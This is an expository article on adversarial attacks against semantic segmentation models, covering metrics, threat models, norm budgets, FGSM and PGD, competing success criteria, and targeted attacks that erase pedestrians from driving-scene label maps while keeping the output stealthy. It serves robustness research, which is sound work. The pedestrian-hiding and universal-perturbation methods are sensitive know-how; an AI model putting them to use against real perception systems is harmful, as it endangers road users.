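# Adversarial examples for semantic segmentation: definitions, threat models, and restricted versus unrestricted attacks

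## Background: segmentation models, their scores and their attackers

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel of an image, producing a label map. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model err, often by changes too small for a person to notice. Much of the early work studied image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label, and the usual definitions come from that work. Applying them to segmentation requires deciding how much of the label map must be wrong for an attack to succeed, and which changes to the image the attacker may make.

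### From image to label map

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, describe a segmentation model as a function $f$. It takes an image of $w \times h$ pixels and returns $K$ numbers for each pixel, one for each class. These numbers are the class scores, or logits. Writing $u_{ijk}$ for the score of class $k$ at pixel $(i,j)$, the predicted label there is the class with the highest score:

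$$m_{ij} = \arg\max_{k} u_{ijk}$$

The label map records only the highest-scoring class at each pixel. If road scores 5.1 at some pixel and pavement scores 5.0, the pixel gets the label road, and any change to the image that raises pavement's score by more than 0.1 relative to road's will change the label.

Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, showed how to turn an ordinary classifier into a segmentation model. They rewrote the classifier's last layers as convolutions, so that the network produced a coarse grid of class scores instead of one set for the whole image, and then enlarged the grid to the size of the image. In their version of the VGG16 classifier, each score on the coarse grid depends on a region of the image 404 pixels across. A change at one pixel can therefore alter labels some distance away, and an attacker who wants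 to flip one label can change pixels anywhere in a large region around it.

### Datasets, background and void

Training and testing both need true label maps, which human annotators draw. Work on attacks often uses three public datasets. Pascal VOC consists of internet photographs with 20 object classes, such as aeroplane and television, and a background class for everything else (Everingham and Winn, 2012, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit*). Cityscapes contains street scenes from 50 cities, mostly German, and has 30 classes for annotation, of which 19 are used for scoring (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*). ADE20K covers many kinds of indoor and outdoor scenes, and its standard benchmark uses the 150 classes that fill the most pixels (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016, *Semantic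 Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*).

In Pascal VOC, background is a class that the model has to predict, and it counts in the average score, though some evaluations of other datasets leave background pixels out. Void, by contrast, means that a pixel has no usable true label. The Pascal VOC annotators put a void border five pixels wide around objects and also used void for ambiguous or heavily occluded objects, while the Cityscapes annotators used it wherever they were unsure. Scoring skips void pixels in both datasets. An attacker can still alter the image at those pixels, which may change the predicted labels of nearby pixels that are scored.

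The true label map is a human judgement, and its reliability differs between datasets. When two annotators labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images, they agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% when Cordts and colleagues excluded void pixels. Zhou and colleagues asked their single ADE20K annotator to redo 61 images after six months, and only 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The differences included sloppy outlines, missing objects and changes of name, such as a large car that became a truck. The annotator used an open list of names rather than the 150 benchmark classes, so disagreement on the benchmark is probably lower. Even so, a model's label for an ADE20K pixel sometimes counts as wrong when a person could have chosen it too.

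### Pixel accuracy, IoU and mIoU

The scores all come from one table of counts. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels of true class $i$ that the model labels as class $j$, and let $t_i = \sum_j n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels that truly belong to class $i$. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label:

$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i n_{ii}}{\sum_i t_i}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is a score for a single class. It divides the correctly labelled pixels of the class by all pixels that are of that class in the true map, the predicted map or both:

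$$\text{IoU}_i = \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}} = \frac{TP_i}{TP_i + FP_i + FN_i}$$

Here $TP_i$ counts the true positives (pixels of class $i$ that the model labels correctly), $FP_i$ the false positives (pixels of other classes that it labels $i$) and $FN_i$ the false negatives (pixels of class $i$ that it labels as something else). Mean IoU, or mIoU, is the unweighted average of $\text{IoU}_i$ over the classes.

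A grid of sixteen pixels is enough to show how the scores differ. R stands for road, C for car and P for person.

```
True map     Prediction A   Prediction B
R R R R      R R R R        R R R R
R C C R      R C C R        C C C R
R C C P      R C C R        C C C P
R R R P      R R R R        R R R P
```

Each prediction gets two pixels wrong. Prediction A misses the person, and prediction B makes the car too wide.

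| | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 14/16 = 87.5% | 14/16 = 87.5% |
| IoU, road | 10/12 = 0.83 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| IoU, car | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| IoU, person | 0/2 = 0.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| mIoU | 0.61 | 0.82 |

Pixel accuracy does not distinguish the two predictions, but mIoU drops sharply for prediction A because the person class, with two pixels, counts as much in the average as the road class, with ten.

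The gap between pixel accuracy and mIoU is just as wide on real data. Zhou and colleagues tested FCN-8s, the most refined of Long and colleagues' networks, on ADE20K and measured a pixel accuracy of 71.32% but an mIoU of only 0.2939. UPerNet-101, a stronger network that they reimplemented, scored 81.01% and 0.4266. Pixel accuracy depends mostly on a few classes, such as wall and floor, that cover far more pixels than the others. Networks tend to label small things such as trays and blankets badly, but these errors hardly affect pixel accuracy. The same attack can therefore look much more severe on one score than on the other.

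mIoU has blind spots of its own. Long and colleagues took true label maps from Pascal VOC, shrank them by a factor of 8, enlarged them again and scored the result as if it were a prediction. It still got an mIoU of 96.4%, and a factor of 32 still gave 86.1%. An attack that only frays the outlines of objects would barely register.

Benchmarks normally calculate mIoU by adding up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over the entire test set before dividing, so the score describes a model's performance on a whole dataset. A single attacked image has a pixel accuracy, but it has no mIoU unless the evaluator adopts a per-image convention. Croce and colleagues point out that dataset-level mIoU is impractical to attack directly, because the effect of changing one image depends on the predictions for all the others.

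### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls these goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without them a claim to have defended a model is often either impossible or trivial to refute. The claim is trivial to refute if the attacker may repaint the entire image, and impossible to refute if the defender may rule each successful attack out of bounds afterwards. Attack success rates, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, also need a stated threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing them directly across threat models or objectives.

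*The Attack Generator*, by Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, works through the three parts for segmentation in automated driving. An untargeted attacker's goal is to cause as many wrong labels as possible, no matter which. A targeted attacker's goal is a particular output, such as the same label map of an empty street for every camera image, or the model's usual map with the pedestrians removed.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can compute how each score responds to each input value. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights. Assion and colleagues distinguish several grades of black-box access. Some attackers can read the class scores, some get only the final labels, some have a limited number of queries, and some cannot observe the output and must build the attack on a substitute model. Even an attacker who gets only labels gets more information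 from each query than they would from an image classifier, because a segmentation model returns a label for every pixel.

White-box access is the usual setting for tests. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this access permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measure of a defence, whereas a defence that depends on secrecy is at risk once the secret is out. This argument supports white-box access as a way to measure defences, but it does not show that the people who might attack a car will have its model's weights.

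Attackers differ most in the changes they are allowed to make. An attacker with direct access to the digital input can set each pixel value separately, while another can only place an object in front of the camera or alter a limited area of the image. Researchers have traditionally focused on the digital case and limited the norm of the change, a measure of its overall size.

### Norms and the epsilon ball

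Take an image $x$ whose colour values run from 0 to 1, and an altered version $x'$. The perturbation is $\delta = x' - x$, a list with one entry for each colour channel of each pixel. Two norms are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance. For either norm, the epsilon ball around $x$ is the set of all images $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget.

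The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. A colour image of 1024 × 512 pixels has 1,572,864 values. Changing all of them by 4/255 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of about 0.016 and an $\ell_2$ norm of about 19.7. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 under both. The single-value change is therefore larger under $\ell_\infty$ but smaller under $\ell_2$, so readers need to know the norm to interpret a value of epsilon.

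The value of $\epsilon$ also depends on the scale used for colour values. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so many papers write $\epsilon$ as a fraction such as 8/255, while others write simply 8. Arnab, Miksik and Torr, in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.25 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. By their estimate, perturbations become visible at about 4, and at 32 they were conspicuous. At 0.25, rounding the values to whole numbers usually removes the perturbation, yet without rounding every network they examined lost at least 9% of its IoU. The networks are old, but the result still shows why a threat model should specify the attacker's capabilities, since this attack works only for someone who can feed unrounded values straight into the model.

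An epsilon ball contains too many images to try one by one, so a white-box attacker uses the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each input value to increase the model's loss $L$, a measure of its error. For segmentation, $L$ is typically a sum of one loss per pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, $x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which moves every value up or down by the full budget. With a budget of 4, a value of 100 becomes 96 or 104. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient each time, $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates it. The projection $\Pi$ moves any image that has left the ball to the nearest point in it. For $\ell_\infty$, it clips each value,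 so the value of 100 can end anywhere from 96 to 104. The method also works for other norms, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes; for $\ell_2$, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is $\epsilon$. Arnab and colleagues used five steps for a budget of 4, whereas *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) says that strong attacks may need thousands to measure robustness accurately. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, so when it fails, a better attack may still succeed.

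### Why the definition for classifiers does not carry over

These concepts came from image classification, where an attack's success is simple to test. For a classifier $C$ and an image with true label $y$, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts an untargeted attack as successful if $C(x') \ne y$, and a targeted one if $C(x') = y^*$, where $y^*$ is the label the attacker wanted. Because the classifier's answer is either right or wrong, two researchers who agree on the norm and the budget will agree on whether a given image is an adversarial example.

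An attack on a segmentation model can corrupt any number of the labels in a label map, from one to all 524,288 for an image of 1024 × 512 pixels. Croce and colleagues therefore describe the attacker's goal as getting as many pixels as possible misclassified. This goal has no threshold at which the attack counts as successful.

If the classifier's condition is applied unchanged to segmentation, with $y$ as the true label map, nearly every ordinary photograph qualifies as an adversarial example with a perturbation of zero. A single wrong pixel is enough to meet the condition, and models usually get some pixels wrong on clean images. At a pixel accuracy of 81%, about one pixel in five is wrong before any attack. A usable definition for segmentation must specify how much of the map an attack has to corrupt (one pixel, some fraction or all of it) and how to treat errors that were already there.

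## One wrong pixel, a fraction of pixels, or every pixel

Researchers have not settled how much of a label map an attack must corrupt to succeed. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that adversarial robustness in segmentation is not clearly defined. Definitions range from the loosest, which is carried over unchanged from classification and needs only one wrong pixel, to the strictest, which require every pixel to be wrong. Most experiments use a threshold between the two.

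### Three criteria and how they nest

Let $d$ be the number of scored pixels in an image, leaving out void. Let $y_i$ be the true label of pixel $i$, and $m_i(x')$ the label that the model predicts there for the altered image $x'$. The number of wrong pixels is

$$W(x') = \#\{\, i : m_i(x') \ne y_i \,\}$$

and $W(x')/d$ is the pixel error, which equals one minus the pixel accuracy. The three criteria are conditions on this count.

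| Criterion | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Existence | $W(x') \ge 1$ |
| Fractional | $W(x')/d > \theta$, with $0 \le \theta < 1$ |
| All-pixel | $W(x') = d$ |

The existence and all-pixel criteria are extreme cases of the fractional criterion. With $\theta = 0$, one wrong pixel is enough, and with $\theta = (d-1)/d$, every pixel must be wrong. Some definitions use "at least" and others use "more than", but the difference is negligible in an image of two million pixels.

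An image that meets the all-pixel criterion also meets the fractional one, and an image that meets the fractional criterion also meets the existence one. The sets of successful images are therefore nested, and the nesting fixes the order of the robustness radii. For a criterion $c$, the robustness radius of an image $x$ is

$$R_c(x) = \inf\{\, \epsilon : \text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \text{ meets } c \,\}$$

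Massena and colleagues give this definition in a general form that accepts any performance score and any condition on it. A looser criterion admits more images, so the nearest admissible image can only be closer:

$$R_{\text{existence}}(x) \;\le\; R_{\theta}(x) \;\le\; R_{\text{all}}(x)$$

On the same set of attacked images, the existence criterion gives the highest success rate and the all-pixel criterion the lowest.

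The gaps between the radii can be large. Suppose an image has four pixels, and the smallest perturbations that make each one wrong on its own measure 0, 1, 3 and 8 on the 0–255 scale. The first pixel is already wrong, so the existence radius is 0. With $\theta = 0.5$, an attack needs three wrong pixels, so the radius is at least 3. The all-pixel radius is at least 8. These last two are lower bounds because a single perturbation has to make all the required pixels wrong at once, and a change that makes one pixel wrong may return another to its correct label.

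In an image of any size, the existence radius equals the radius of the most fragile pixel, and the all-pixel radius is at least the radius of the most resistant pixel. Each of the two strict criteria can therefore depend on a single pixel, even in an image with two million pixels.

### Definitions in use

Several papers state that an attack should make every pixel wrong, but then accept less. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, define an adversarial example for segmentation as an image that lies within a fixed distance of a natural image and on which the model misclassifies every pixel. A footnote allows a weaker version in which most pixels are wrong, with no threshold given for "most". *SegPGD* (2022), which adapts the PGD attack to segmentation, also defines the attacker's goal as making the model misclassify every pixel.

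Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack from *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), minimises a loss, which the attacker can do by making every target pixel wrong. The published algorithm stops early only when no target pixel is still correct. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed point out in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) that the official code stops once 99% are wrong, and explain that on a dataset like Cityscapes the attack rarely reaches 100%, even after hundreds of steps.

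Rony and colleagues use the same threshold. They look for the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that makes the predicted label differ from the true one at every pixel, which means more than two million constraints for a full-size Cityscapes image of 2048 × 1024 pixels. They count an attack as successful if it satisfies 99% of these constraints, reasoning that, for security purposes, a map that is wrong almost everywhere is already a failure of the model. About 21,000 pixels can therefore remain correct. The threshold also affects the measured radius, because their algorithm gradually drops the most resistant pixels, which would otherwise tend to make the perturbation larger.

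They concede that any threshold is arbitrary and that a lower one could also correspond to a poor segmentation. They keep it at 99% because reaching that level with very small perturbations shows how effective their attack is. This is a good reason to use 99% for comparing attacks but a weaker one for judging models, because a model that mislabels 90% of an image has also failed.

In *AdvSPADE*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2019) use the fractional criterion with $\theta = 0.95$ for both restricted and unrestricted attacks. They explicitly reject the existence criterion because they think an image is adversarial only if the majority of its pixels are misclassified, not just one. A majority would correspond to $\theta = 0.5$, so their threshold is much stricter than their stated principle.

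*On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) requires the pixel error to reach a level $\mu$. It runs its attacks with a target of 99% and also reports results at lower levels, such as 90%. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (Qu, Li and Wang, 2023) sets no threshold. Its attacker maximises $W(x')$ within a budget, and the result is a pixel accuracy rather than success or failure.

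### Errors that precede the attack

Even accurate models make errors on clean images that meet the existence criterion. Croce and colleagues measured 93.4% pixel accuracy for a Pascal VOC model they trained in the standard way. The most accurate Cityscapes model that Rony and colleagues tested reaches 96.7%, which leaves roughly 69,000 wrong pixels in a full-size image if every pixel is counted.

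The existence radius of nearly every image is therefore zero, whether or not the model is robust. Massena and colleagues note that their lower bound on the radius is zero whenever the accuracy on the clean image is already below the threshold. Low values of $\theta$ therefore have the same defect. With $\theta = 0.1$, a model with 81% pixel accuracy on ADE20K would count as successfully attacked on a typical unperturbed image.

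Excluding unaltered images from the definition, as Poursaeed and colleagues do, does not solve this. Under the existence criterion, an attacker could change one colour value by a trivial amount and keep every error the model already made.

A more useful repair is to change the reference. Instead of comparing the attacked prediction with the true label map, an evaluator can compare it with the model's own prediction on the clean image and count the pixels that changed:

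$$C(x') = \#\{\, i : m_i(x') \ne m_i(x) \,\}$$

Massena and colleagues use "stability" for the share of pixels whose predicted label doesn't change. Poursaeed and colleagues draw the same distinction for whole images, between accuracy, which uses the true label, and the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes. For a single pixel, the result differs in two of the five possible cases depending on whether the new prediction is compared with the true label or with the original prediction.

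| Clean prediction | Attacked prediction | Counts in $W$ (true map) | Counts in $C$ (clean prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | no | no |
| right | wrong | yes | yes |
| wrong | same wrong label | yes | no |
| wrong | different wrong label | yes | yes |
| wrong | right | no | yes |

A pixel that was already wrong and keeps the same label no longer counts as an effect of the attack, but a pixel that the perturbation happens to correct does.

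The errors on the clean image limit how far the two counts can drift apart. A pixel that is wrong after the attack either was wrong before or has changed, so $W(x') \le W(x) + C(x')$. A pixel that has changed must be wrong before the attack, after it or both times, so $C(x') \le W(x) + W(x')$. Together these give

$$|\,W(x') - C(x')\,| \;\le\; W(x)$$

If a model labels a Cityscapes image with 96% accuracy, measuring an attack's damage against the ground truth instead of the model's original prediction can change the result by at most 4% of the pixels. On an ADE20K image labeled with 81% accuracy, the difference can reach 19%, so an attack that changes half the predicted labels could leave anywhere from 31% to 69% of the pixels wrong. Poursaeed and colleagues justify treating their two measures as nearly interchangeable by assuming that the model is highly accurate on natural images, which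 is doubtful for ADE20K.

Comparing against the clean prediction requires no annotation, so Massena and colleagues propose stability as something a system could check while it is running. A stable model can still be useless, so stability is informative only alongside clean accuracy. For example, a model that labels every pixel of every image as road has perfect stability and an infinite radius because its output never changes.

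Even with the new reference, the existence criterion remains extremely sensitive. The radius now depends only on the pixel whose label is easiest to change, and in a map with many outlines some pixel is likely to have two nearly tied class scores. An attack that changes one such pixel's label from road to pavement would succeed, although the change would probably make no difference to the system that uses the map.

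Massena and colleagues also mention that the condition for success can depend on the clean score, which keeps the true map as the reference while allowing for errors the model makes before the attack. For example, the attacker might have to push accuracy below half of its original value, or below 46.7% for the Pascal VOC model at 93.4%. An image with some correct pixels then no longer has a zero radius, but this condition still requires a choice of fraction, and a less accurate model has a lower threshold to stay above.

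### One pixel that holds out

The all-pixel criterion has the opposite problem. An attack that corrupts 2,097,151 of the 2,097,152 pixels in a Cityscapes image still doesn't meet it. A defender could exploit this by fixing the label of one scored pixel in advance, for example by always labelling a pixel near the top of the frame as sky. On every image where that label is correct, no perturbation could meet the criterion, so the model would have an infinite all-pixel radius however badly it labelled the other pixels.

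The criterion also excludes some attacks that destroy all the useful content of a map. If an attack makes a model label an entire Pascal VOC photograph as background, every object disappears from the map, but the true background pixels are labeled correctly. The attack therefore fails the all-pixel criterion and usually fails at $\theta = 0.95$ too. Rony and colleagues test attacks of this kind, but they treat them as targeted and measure how many pixels received the attacker's chosen label.

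Lowering the requirement to 99% removes the dependence on a single pixel, but a failure to reach it may still show only that the attack got stuck. Halmosi and Jelasity compared models that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Two of the models were trained on batches that were half clean and half attacked, and others on attacked images only. The attack that Rony and colleagues designed failed to reach 99% pixel error on a significant proportion of test images for the half-and-half models, but could reach it on the others with large perturbations. A different attack, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, cut the half-and-half models' mIoU from about 70% to below 1%, while the models trained only on attacked images kept roughly 10 to 14%. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that the half-and-half training had made the gradients misleading, so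 that some attacks stalled.

For an undefended model, the threshold may hardly matter. Halmosi and Jelasity show a Cityscapes image on which an invisible perturbation of $\ell_\infty$ norm 0.0011, about 0.28 on the 0–255 scale, made an ordinarily trained network misclassify 99.18% of pixels. An attack that meets one threshold also meets every lower one, so the radius at any lower threshold is no larger than 0.0011 for this image. The threshold matters more for models that resist attack to some degree, which are the ones that evaluators most need to compare.

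Reporting several thresholds avoids some of the arbitrariness of choosing one. For each error level, Halmosi and Jelasity plot the share of images whose smallest known perturbation exceeds a given size, treating the perturbation as infinite when an attack did not reach that level. They use the same attack runs for all levels. Those runs aimed for 99% error, so the curves for lower levels probably overstate the perturbation needed, since an attack aiming for 50% could have stopped earlier. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) reports a robustness value, the percentage of pixels that remain robust under attack, instead of using a yes-or-no criterion.

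### When success rate and mIoU disagree

Many evaluations report mIoU but no success rate, although the two metrics can rank two attacks differently, as they did in experiments by Shen and colleagues. They had built a generator of unrestricted attacks and, for comparison, ran FGSM and PGD on real Cityscapes images against the segmentation network DRN-D-105. The budgets are $\ell_\infty$ bounds on the 0–255 scale, and an attack succeeds if more than 95% of pixels are wrong.

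| Attack | $\epsilon$ | mIoU | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.756 | not applicable |
| FGSM | 0.25 | 0.557 | 0% |
| FGSM | 1 | 0.408 | 0% |
| FGSM | 8 | 0.196 | 0% |
| FGSM | 32 | 0.009 | 15.6% |
| PGD | 0.25 | 0.557 | 0% |
| PGD | 1 | 0.339 | 0% |
| PGD | 8 | 0.036 | 22.2% |
| PGD | 32 | 0.013 | 33.8% |

FGSM at a budget of 32 is the most damaging attack in the table when measured by mIoU. However, PGD at a budget of 8 has a higher success rate, and PGD at 32 has more than twice the success rate of FGSM at 32. FGSM at 8 reduces the network's mIoU by about three-quarters, but its success rate is zero.

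Shen and colleagues also tested AdvGAN, an attack that trains a neural network to produce norm-bounded perturbations. In one configuration, raising the budget from 8 to 32 made the attack look stronger by mIoU, which fell from 0.055 to 0.044, but weaker by success rate, which fell from 7.8% to 6.4%.

A worked case shows how a very low mIoU can go with a modest success rate. Suppose an attack makes the model label everything as one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, and that this class truly covers 17% of the pixels. Its IoU is 0.17, because the intersection is 17% of the pixels and the union is all of them. The other 18 classes score zero, so

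$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{0.17}{19} \approx 0.009$$

This matches the FGSM figure at a budget of 32. But 17% of the pixels are still correct, so the pixel error is only 83%. If the class had the same share in every image, the success rate at $\theta = 0.95$ would be zero. In real street scenes the share varies, and the attack would succeed on images where the class covers less than 5%, which could produce a rate such as 15.6%. The actual predictions under FGSM may well have been more mixed, so this is only one way both figures could have arisen.

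The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose that ten of 19 classes are rare and together cover 4% of every image. An attack leaves those pixels correct and mislabels all the others, using only the nine common classes. The pixel error is 96%, so the attack succeeds on every image. But each rare class keeps an IoU of 1 and each common class falls to 0, so the mIoU is 10/19, or about 0.53.

| | Pixel error | Success rate at $\theta = 0.95$ | mIoU |
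|---|---|---|---|
| Everything labelled as one class with a 17% share | 83% | 0% | 0.009 |
| Only ten rare classes left correct | 96% | 100% | 0.53 |

The difference arises because mIoU weights every class equally. Croce and colleagues quantify the effect on single pixels with an upper bound on mIoU. The IoU of a class cannot exceed the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly, so mIoU cannot exceed the average of those shares over the classes. In that average, a correct pixel of class $s$ has a weight proportional to $1/N_s$, where $N_s$ is the number of pixels of that class in the test set. A pixel from a class that covers 0.1% of the test set therefore has a hundred times the weight of one from a class that covers 10%. For this reason, Rony and colleagues consider mIoU biased towards small regions and prefer the share of wrong pixels regardless of class.

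The choice of score affected what Shen and colleagues concluded. They state that FGSM and PGD can barely attack the networks at budgets of 0.25, 1 and 8. For the two smaller budgets this is true of the success rate, but PGD at a budget of 1 had already cut the mIoU by more than half. The attacks were also weak, because their formula for the number of PGD steps gives two steps at a budget of 1 and only one at 0.25, which explains why the PGD result at 0.25 is identical to FGSM's. Three years later, Rony and colleagues reached 99% pixel error on other ordinarily trained Cityscapes networks with average perturbations below 1. The zeros in the table therefore don't show that such networks withstand small perturbations, since they come from early attacks scored against a strict threshold.

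### The same fraction, different pixels

A count of wrong pixels doesn't show which pixels are wrong. A pedestrian who fills 1% of a Cityscapes image covers about 100 × 210 pixels. If an attack erases the pedestrian from the label map and changes nothing else, the pixel error rises by one percentage point, perhaps from 4% to 5%. Under a success threshold of 0.95 or 0.99, this attack fails by a wide margin.

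Lowering $\theta$ does not help much. The threshold would have to lie between 0.04 and 0.05 to register the erased pedestrian in this example, and many clean images would exceed it. If errors were measured against the clean prediction instead, a threshold just below 0.01 would register the erased pedestrian, but it would also register an attack that spread the same number of errors along the edges of buildings.

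mIoU is only somewhat more responsive. If an attack removed every pedestrian from the entire test set, the IoU of the person class would fall to zero, but with 19 classes the average would drop by at most 1/19, or about 0.05. Attacks with nearly this effect exist. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, created imperceptible perturbations that made a network misclassify almost all pixels of one chosen class and left its predictions elsewhere nearly unchanged.

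## Attacks aimed at chosen objects and regions

An attacker who wants to hide pedestrians, as Fischer and colleagues did, gains nothing from errors elsewhere in the label map and may want to avoid them because they could reveal the attack. Such an attack barely changes an error count over all pixels, so a suitable criterion has to score the pixels inside and outside the chosen region separately.

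### Two fractions

Let $S$ be the set of pixels whose labels the attacker wants to change, such as all pixels that the model labels as person on the clean image. As before, $d$ is the number of scored pixels, and $m_i(x)$ and $m_i(x')$ are the predicted labels of pixel $i$ before and after the attack. The changed fraction is the share of $S$ that gets a different label:

$$A(x') = \frac{\#\{\, i \in S : m_i(x') \ne m_i(x) \,\}}{|S|}$$

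If the attacker wants a particular new label $t_i$ at each of these pixels, the targeted fraction counts only the pixels that get it:

$$A_t(x') = \frac{\#\{\, i \in S : m_i(x') = t_i \,\}}{|S|}$$

The preserved fraction is the share of the other pixels that keep their label:

$$P(x') = \frac{\#\{\, i \notin S : m_i(x') = m_i(x) \,\}}{d - |S|}$$

An attack meets the regional criterion if $A$ (or $A_t$) is at least $\alpha$ and $P$ is at least $\beta$, for example with both thresholds at 0.9. Papers on such attacks usually report the fractions without setting thresholds.

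The choice between $A$ and $A_t$ can determine whether an attack counts as successful. Cityscapes, for example, has separate classes for person and rider. If an attacker wants all pedestrian pixels labeled road but the attack labels them rider, $A$ is 1 and $A_t$ is 0. A braking system that uses the map would still detect a human in the road.

The two fractions also cover very different numbers of pixels. If $s = |S|/d$ is the region's share of the image, the share of all labels that change is

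$$\frac{C(x')}{d} = sA + (1-s)(1-P)$$

With $s = 0.01$, one percentage point of $P$ represents 99 times as many pixels as one percentage point of $A$. Even a preserved fraction of 97% means that the attack has also changed labels outside the target region, over an area about three times its size.

All three fractions use the model's prediction on the clean image as the reference. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, point out that an attacker does not have the true label map and must work from the model's predictions. If the model already misses a pedestrian on the clean image, that pedestrian contributes no pixels to $S$, and the miss does not count as a success for the attack.

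### The erased pedestrian

In the earlier example, a pedestrian covers 1% of a Cityscapes image. Suppose the model labels the pedestrian perfectly on the clean image, uses the label "person" nowhere else, and gets 4% of the image's pixels wrong, all outside the pedestrian. The attack makes the model label the whole pedestrian as the road and buildings behind, and changes no other labels.

The table compares this attack with two others. One adds the same number of errors along the edges of buildings, without using the label "person". The other gives every pixel in the image a new, wrong label.

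| | Pedestrian erased | New errors on building edges | Every label new and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence criterion | met | met | met |
| Fractional criterion, $\theta = 0.95$ | not met | not met | met |
| Pixel accuracy (96% before) | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| IoU of person in this image (1 before) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Changed fraction $A$ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Preserved fraction $P$ | 100% | 99% | 0% |
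| Regional criterion, $\alpha = \beta = 0.9$ | met | not met | not met |

Neither pixel accuracy nor the existence and fractional criteria distinguish the erased pedestrian from the frayed buildings. The IoU of the person class does, but only when it is computed on a single image, and it gives the erased pedestrian the same score as the ruined map. When IoU is pooled over a whole test set, erasing a pedestrian who makes up 0.1% of the person pixels lowers the class's IoU by at most 0.001.

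The last column shows a limitation of the regional criterion. An attack that ruins the entire map hides the pedestrian just as thoroughly, but it fails the criterion because it preserves nothing. The preserved fraction measures stealth rather than harm. Metzen and colleagues want the output to look roughly as a person monitoring the system would expect, which Assion and colleagues call output imperceptibility. If no person or program checks the label maps, $A$ alone describes the danger to the pedestrian.

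Stealth matters when something checks the model's predictions. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) consider attacks that omit a class or impose a ready-made map generally harder to detect than those that disturb pixels independently. Their detector uses the model's uncertainty at each pixel, and they report an average optimal detection accuracy of 89.36% over many attacks and networks. A plausible label map may therefore not be enough to avoid detection, although we can infer little from this average about how well the detector catches the stealthy attacks.

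### Erasing a class

To erase a class, the attacker needs a complete target label map. Fischer and colleagues built one from the model's prediction on the clean image. They gave each pixel labelled person the label of the nearest pixel with a different label, so a pedestrian standing on a pavement in front of a wall would become part pavement and part wall. All other pixels kept their predicted labels.

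The attack perturbed the image step by step to bring the prediction closer to the target label map, changing each colour value by at most 1 per step on the 0–255 scale. The model was an FCN-8s network, and the images were Cityscapes validation images reduced to 1024 × 512 pixels. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 10, the attack changed the predicted label of over 85% of person pixels and preserved the prediction for over 97% of the background. The 85% includes person pixels that received any label other than person, even if it was not the target label.

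Fischer and colleagues also tried restricting the perturbation to pixels the model had classified as person. At small budgets, this preserved the background segmentation better but changed fewer person pixels. At larger budgets, the attack again hid most of them. They concluded that the noise on the people matters most.

Metzen and colleagues took on the harder task of finding a single perturbation that hides pedestrians in any image, because an attacker in the physical world has to prepare the perturbation before knowing what the camera will see. They used the same nearest-neighbour target maps and averaged the gradient over 1,700 training images that contained pedestrians. To keep the perturbation from overfitting to those images, they made it repeat in tiles of 512 × 512 pixels.

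Pedestrians occupy so little of a typical image that an ordinary loss, averaged over all pixels, mostly rewards leaving the background alone. Metzen and colleagues therefore added a weight $\omega$. With $L_i$ for the loss at pixel $i$, measured against its target label, the attacker minimises

$$L_\omega = \frac{1}{d}\Big(\omega \sum_{i \in S} L_i + (1-\omega) \sum_{i \notin S} L_i\Big)$$

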